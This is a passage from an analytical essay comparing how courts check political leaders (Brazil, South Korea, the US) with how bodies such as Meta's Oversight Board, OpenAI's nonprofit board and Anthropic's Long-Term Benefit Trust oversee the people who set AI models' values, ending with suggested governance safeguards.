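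In September 2025, a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former President Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. The panel voted four to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The court went ahead with the trial even though the US government had imposed heavy tariffs on Brazil that summer, partly in protest at it.

The Brazilian case is a weaker example of impartial justice. Prosecutors said the plotters had considered killing Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who still oversaw the case and voted to convict. Another justice on the panel had been the personal lawyer of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had defeated Bolsonaro. The evidence against Bolsonaro was substantial, but the court's independence from him did not guarantee that it was neutral.

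The main difference from Hungary and Poland is how much power the leader still had when the court ruled.

| Country | Leader's position | Control over choosing judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, from 2010 | In office, with two thirds of parliament | The governing party took it | Government captured the court |
| Poland, 2015–16 | PiS had a majority in parliament and an allied president | The governing party took it | Government captured the court |
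| South Korea, 2025 | Suspended, with opponents controlling parliament | President, parliament and chief justice each chose three | Court removed him |
| Brazil, 2025 | Out of office since the start of 2023 | Bolsonaro had appointed two of eleven justices | Court convicted him |

Neither Yoon nor Bolsonaro could refuse to publish the ruling against him or add friendly judges. Both had also failed to get enough help from the armed forces. In South Korea, soldiers had not stopped legislators from voting, and two of Brazil's three military commanders testified that they had refused to join Bolsonaro's plan. The courts probably mattered a good deal, since a different ruling would have returned Yoon to office, but voters, legislators and soldiers had begun to stop the two men before the courts ruled.

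*How Courts Undermine Democracy* (2026) puts more weight on who chooses the judges. It argues that even courts independent of the elected government often damage democracy, and that a court can be captured when one person or group controls appointments. Turkey's Constitutional Court, for example, opposed elected politicians partly by banning political parties. South Korea's divided appointment system fits the argument well, because no single politician could have filled the court with allies.

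Public opinion can also help courts restrain leaders, if people trust the judges. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll 2025) draws on survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. A court that people see as independent can damage a leader politically for breaking the constitution, but a weak court can't. This suggests that capturing a court also helps a government by making the public less likely to listen to any judge who still objects. In Israel, where there were huge public protests, the government has so far obeyed the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against part of its judicial overhaul.

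However, what people say in a survey may not predict what they do when their own party attacks the court. In *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend found support for an independent judiciary in all nine European countries where they ran experiments, but they expect growing polarization to test that support. PiS became more popular while taking over the Tribunal, mostly because of a strong economy and generous welfare programs.

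Courts may also help before a crisis begins. *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (Staton, Reenock and Holsinger 2022) argues that judges help democracies survive by calming conflicts between political leaders. A government accused of breaking the rules can explain itself in court, and its opponents may accept the answer instead of protesting in the streets. Leaders who expect to have to explain themselves may also break the rules less often. The book tests this theory with a century of data from around the world. If the theory is right, counting only open confrontations between courts and governments will miss much of what courts contribute.

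Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The cases also concern whether a democracy survives, not whether a court protects an unpopular group. In South Korea, for example, the court sided with a large majority of elected legislators.

### Has the US government obeyed its courts?

The United States has been somewhere between these two groups since January 2025. President Trump's party has controlled Congress, but he has not changed the size of the Supreme Court or taken away its power to review his actions.

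The government has generally complied with the Supreme Court's most prominent rulings against it. In December 2025 the Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois while the case continued, and he withdrew the troops from Chicago. In February 2026 it held that a law on economic emergencies did not allow him to impose tariffs. The government stopped collecting those tariffs, but Trump immediately announced new ones under a different law.

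Its record in the lower courts is much worse. In July 2025 the Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration. It found accusations that officials had defied or frustrated the court in 57 of them, or about 35 percent. Some of the accusations came from the people suing, so the share of cases with real violations may be lower.

More direct evidence comes from Minnesota, where the government carried out a large immigration operation that winter. In January 2026 the state's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 court orders that he said Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. The list omits the total number of orders, so it doesn't show how often the agency complied. But 96 violations in one state in one month are hard to explain as isolated mistakes.

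Some cases fall between obedience and defiance. In March 2025 the US government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to a prison in El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden sending him there. In April the Supreme Court told the government to "facilitate" his release. Officials said for weeks that they had no power to bring him back, then brought him back in June to face criminal charges.

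Crocker's *To Keep Government Generally Within the Bounds of Law* introduces a 2026 collection of essays on whether judicial review is in danger. Three contributors, William Baude, Samuel Bray and Marin Levy, think the United States is slipping into a crisis of judicial authority. They cite evidence that the executive branch has ignored judgments, accused judges of invented wrongdoing and tacitly encouraged retaliation against them.

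Crocker takes her title from a standard that Richard Fallon and Daniel Meltzer proposed in 1991, which requires courts to correct enough violations, though not all, to keep the government generally within the law. She interprets "enough" as enough to deter officials from further violations. A few famous victories don't meet that standard if officials can break the law in thousands of ordinary cases with few consequences.

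The Supreme Court has made the test harder to pass. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), it held that federal judges generally can't issue "universal" injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. A judge can usually protect only the people who sued, so the government can obey every order and still apply an unlawful policy to everyone else. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a whole group, can sometimes protect the whole group. Lawyers used one to protect the newborns affected by Trump's order on birthright citizenship.

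Courts can protect importers who pay an illegal tariff more easily than immigrants in detention. An importer can wait for the Supreme Court to rule and then ask for the money back. Many detainees need a judge to order their own release or forbid their transfer to another state, and officials can move them before a lawyer reaches the court. If officials have already put a detainee on a plane, there may be no practical way to undo the violation, even if the detainee wins the case.

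## What does this record imply for unelected experts who set the values of AI?

The companies that build AI models choose which values to train into them. They decide, for instance, how a model should answer a teenager who asks about abortion, or whether it should help a government identify its critics. Nobody elects the people who make these choices. Defenders of this arrangement can argue, much as Ely did about judges, that experts who don't need votes will protect people whom a majority would neglect.

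### Who writes the values?

Anthropic trains its model Claude using a long document it calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document directly shapes Claude's behavior and is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. According to *About Claude's Constitution*, an unofficial site, Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and the other main contributors include Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, all at Anthropic. Olah and Kaplan are two of the company's seven co-founders.

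OpenAI's staff write a similar document, the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above those of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' rules above users' requests. Both companies have asked members of the public for their views, but staff decide what to adopt.

The people who write an AI's values answer to executives, who answer to a board of directors. At Anthropic, a small group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business. Neither the trustees nor the foundation's directors write the values. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

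### Are these bodies like courts?

People were comparing company oversight with courts before these documents existed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), imagined a body "almost like a Supreme Court" that would make final decisions about what people could post. The constitutional scholar Noah Feldman had suggested the idea to the company, whose Oversight Board began work in 2020. Feldman also helped design Anthropic's trust, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

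The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made a careful case for such a board in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (2019). She thought it could clear blockages in the company's rule-making, such as blind spots and inertia, and give public reasons that might lead people to accept rules they disliked. Her view is close to Ely's idea of the judge as referee. Josh Cowls and colleagues (2022) are warier in *Constitutional Metaphors*, which examines how the "supreme court" label helps legitimize a private company's power over speech.

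Claude's constitution invites the same comparison. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that Anthropic's other guidance must comply with the constitution, much as ordinary laws must comply with a country's. But Lawfare questions whether outsiders who examine the text will ever have real authority to amend it. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that a company's principles lack the legitimacy of a constitution that citizens helped to write. He proposed that the public help draft the principles and that "AI courts" interpret them in particular cases.

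The critics have the stronger argument about Claude's constitution. A constitutional court applies a text that other people wrote and that it cannot change, while Anthropic writes, interprets and amends its own. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, calls amendment the first question to ask about any constitution, and Anthropic can amend Claude's whenever it likes. Anthropic's trust chooses the people who supervise the decision-makers, so its role is closer to that of the president and Senate when they choose judges than to that of a court. The closest equivalent to a judicial veto is at OpenAI, where a safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

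### Four questions to ask

Even if the comparison with courts is loose, the research on courts suggests what to look for. Each of these questions has an answer that outsiders could in principle check:

1. **Who appoints and removes the experts, and have the experts ever held out against those people?** Dahl argued that regular appointments kept justices close to the politicians who chose them. Evidence of independence would be a decision that the appointers strongly opposed and that was still in force a few years later.
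2. **Who has to carry out the decisions, and what does it cost them?** Rosenberg found that rulings usually fail unless someone outside the court rewards compliance or punishes defiance. One can list the people whose cooperation a decision needs, and see what they did when it was expensive.
3. **Who created the body, when, and what did they stand to keep?** Hirschl thinks elites empower judges when they fear losing control. The date matters, because one can compare it with the date when the founders' own position began to weaken.
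4. **Which organized groups can act when the company breaks a commitment?** Chilton and Versteeg found that rights worked best when people exercised them through organizations such as unions and churches. A group counts here if it can sue, strike, vote or complain to someone with the power to respond.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has the longest record of the three bodies, though it mostly rules on social media posts. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other members. It still funds the Board, according to Digital Journal. Members serve fixed terms, and the Board's charter does not allow anyone to remove them because of how they ruled.

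The Board's members have used that protection, overturning Meta's original decision in most of the cases they have decided. They pick those cases from a huge number of appeals, however, so the rate is weak evidence about Meta's decisions in general. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, it asked the Board to settle the matter, much as the politicians Hirschl describes leave judges to take the blame for hard questions. The Board upheld the suspension but told the company to choose a definite penalty itself.

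The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about Meta's rules do not, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. Meta has upheld the rulings, according to the Board's five-year report, as summarized in Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*. Obeying a ruling takes little effort, because an employee only has to restore or remove some content. In 2023 the Board told Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend his accounts. Suspending them would have meant confronting a government.

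The published figures on recommendations look high, but they use generous definitions:

| Who reports it | Figure | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | 74% of 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work that Meta reports it already does |
| Meta | 80% of 326 | Meta has committed to implementing it or to exploring whether it can |

The first row comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* and the second from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. Neither figure is the share of recommendations that Meta has carried out, though the Board does require proof from Meta before it accepts that a change has happened, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 that would get no further updates. The list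 presumably leaves out recommendations that Meta finished earlier, so it doesn't give an overall completion rate, but it shows how much of the headline figure can be work still under way.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and about gay and transgender people. The Board had no power to stop this. In a set of decisions that April, it criticized Meta for acting hastily and for not publishing an assessment of the effect on human rights. It also agreed with Meta that two posts misgendering transgender people could stay up, and recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the company's rules. Dahl's distinction between major and minor policies applies here, because the Board usually prevails on single posts but not on the rules that matter most to Meta.

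Some recommendations have helped people who had few other defenders. After a Board decision about protests in Iran, Instagram posts containing a slogan against the country's leader, Ali Khamenei, rose by 29 percent, according to mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Events in Iran could account for part of the rise, but the decision plausibly stopped Meta from deleting political speech. Users can appeal to the Board and campaign groups can send it comments, but neither can force Meta to follow a recommendation.

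### OpenAI's board

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The board had the legal power to fire him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and investors wanted Altman back. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*).

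This is the clearest confrontation between an AI company's overseers and the people they oversee, and the overseers lost. It is weaker evidence about values, because an independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. But it shows that a board needs cooperation from people it cannot command, as the judges in Little Rock did. Employees were the best organized group in the dispute, and they sided with the chief executive. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a high price. Chilton and Versteeg's finding about organized groups therefore comes with a caveat here, because the group best able to act may not want what the public outside the company needs.

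Organized outsiders had more success in 2025. OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Charities, former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May. Under the arrangement completed in October, the nonprofit holds 26 percent of the business and can still appoint and remove the business's directors. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

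An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power closely resembles the second veto that Fallon recommends for courts. A release normally needs approval only from Altman or someone he designates, who acts on the advice of an internal safety group, but the committee can then halt it. Enforcing a halt should be fairly easy, because the company only has to hold the model back, and a state official can go to court if the company releases it anyway.

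The committee's independence is harder to judge. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, so they would be overruling decisions they had helped supervise. Two partial exceptions are the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. There is no well-known case of the committee stopping a release that Altman wanted, so it has not yet passed Dahl's test in public.

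The agreement may also change. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general directly, so the strongest outside check on OpenAI's unelected directors comes from elected officials.

### Anthropic's trust

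Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust into investment documents in 2021 and gave it special shares in 2023. The stated reason was that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders, while AI could do great harm to people who own no shares. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must give a board committee advance notice of a new appointment, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

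A body that picks its own members does not follow Dahl's pattern, because no president or shareholder regularly replaces them with allies. The trust can therefore resist the company, but nobody outside can correct the trust if it drifts. Madison thought a self-appointed guardian of minorities was precarious for this reason. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a similar point to Stokel-Walker, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

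The trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it has not always used that power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in late October, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), explains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties under the charter then in force. The vacancy may not have affected any decision, but for about five months the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors.

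Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the new rules limit the trust in other ways. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's filing, reports that a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the trust's four seats and let employees vote on it instead. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on this committee. If the trust lost that seat, it would have chosen only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

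Job prospects could also weaken the trustees' insulation. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Federal judges don't face that temptation because they have life tenure.

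Hirschl's question about timing has two answers, because Anthropic's founders created two protections at different times. They set up the trust while they still controlled the company, and it stood to take a majority of the board away from them and their investors. That is hard to describe as self-preservation, except in the sense that they wanted their mission to survive later investors. The founders' special share fits Hirschl's theory much better. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, starting just before the public could buy shares. The founders had no extra votes before then, and Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Without the special share, the public offering could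 have left outside investors with more influence over the three board seats that the trust does not fill.

Few organized groups can act if Anthropic breaks a promise about Claude's values. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. Only shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, and since the share sale they have needed at least $2 million of stock. Employees vote on a few limited matters. People who use Claude, or are harmed by someone else's use of it, have no formal power.

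Much about the trust remains unknown. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that its governing terms were still undisclosed, though the prospectus has since revealed some of them. No trustee has publicly described a disagreement with the company, and no one outside knows whether the trust has ever changed the constitution's text or delayed a model. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warns that OpenAI's crisis showed how far real power in an AI company can differ from power on paper.

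### Why training a model differs from enforcing a ruling

A fairly small team can change a model's values with a training run, after which every copy of the model has the new training, whereas desegregating schools required the cooperation of thousands of officials. Rosenberg's constraint is therefore much weaker for AI values than for court rulings, and an expert body that actually controlled training could achieve reforms that judges could not.

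Experts who set an AI's values still face some constraints. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, so a good decision can still fail for technical reasons. Protecting people may also reduce revenue, which would give executives a motive to resist. And people who dislike one company's values can use another company's model, or modify one whose weights anyone can download.

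But bad decisions about an AI's values can be carried out as easily as good ones. People who objected to *Brown* and *Dobbs* limited the effect of both rulings. If AI models take over more of the work of officials, clerks and doctors, fewer people will be able to refuse to carry out a decision, and whoever chooses the models' values will have more power than any court has had.

Anthropic argues in Claude's constitution that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed help from soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse such help, as a reluctant official might, even if Anthropic asks for it. But this protection lasts only while the people in charge of training leave it in place. Courts are vulnerable in a similar way, since a government that can replace the judges does not need to defy their rulings, as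 Poland's showed.

The evidence on these bodies is also thin. The best studies of courts compared large numbers of towns or school districts, but there are only three of these bodies to compare. Nobody has measured how different oversight arrangements affect what models do to vulnerable people. The one open confrontation is famous because it was dramatic, but quieter influence is hard to see. Executives may drop a plan because they expect a safety committee to object, as Casper thought Congress might when it expected the Court to object, and this would leave no public trace.

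### The hopeful reading

Several findings about courts favor insulated experts. The sentencing studies suggest that officials can have less reason to be harsh when they don't answer to voters, and the Swiss study suggests that unpopular groups do better when decision-makers must give reasons that can be reviewed. AI companies already publish more of their intentions than many public agencies do. Anyone with access to a model can also test whether it behaves as the company promised, which takes far less work than checking how thousands of officials carry out a court ruling.

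*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) compared two versions of a model, one trained on principles from the public and the other on principles written by Anthropic's staff. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on the public principles. The version trained on them showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories and was about equally capable. This result doesn't support the assumption that insulated experts will be fairer than the public, but it comes from a single experiment with an older model, and the researchers still had to turn the public's suggestions into usable training principles.

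### What safeguards would each finding suggest?

If Dahl is right, the most important safeguard is to keep the company's leaders from choosing or rewarding the experts. Giving each expert a single long term, as the American Bar Association proposed for state judges, would help, and so would barring them from working at the company for several years afterward. Splitting the appointments among several bodies, as South Korea does for its Constitutional Court, could help too.

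In Rosenberg's account, courts succeeded in redrawing electoral districts partly because they could stop an election under an illegal map. An oversight body would have similar leverage if an AI company could not release a model, or change the values it trains into one, without the body's written approval. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator or attorney general, would also need to be able to punish it for going ahead without that approval.

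Someone persuaded by Hirschl would worry most about the founding documents. The remedy would be to let outsiders help write them and to publish them in full, including the terms on which founders or investors can change or dissolve the body. Chilton and Versteeg's results suggest giving existing organizations, such as disability groups, unions or civil liberties groups, a right to file complaints and receive an answer. Employees who report broken commitments would also need protection from retaliation.

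Making experts harder to remove protects them from the company, but it also keeps them in place when they are wrong, and errors in a widely used model could affect far more people than one bad court ruling. Anthropic tried to allow for this by letting a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune calls this provision a kill switch, since investors could also use it to end the trust for bad reasons.

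The Swiss reform avoided much of this problem because it relied on outside review rather than on making the councillors harder to remove. An AI company could do something similar, whoever appoints its experts. It could publish its reasons for each important change to a model's values and let an outside reviewer send back any change that treats a group worse without a good reason.
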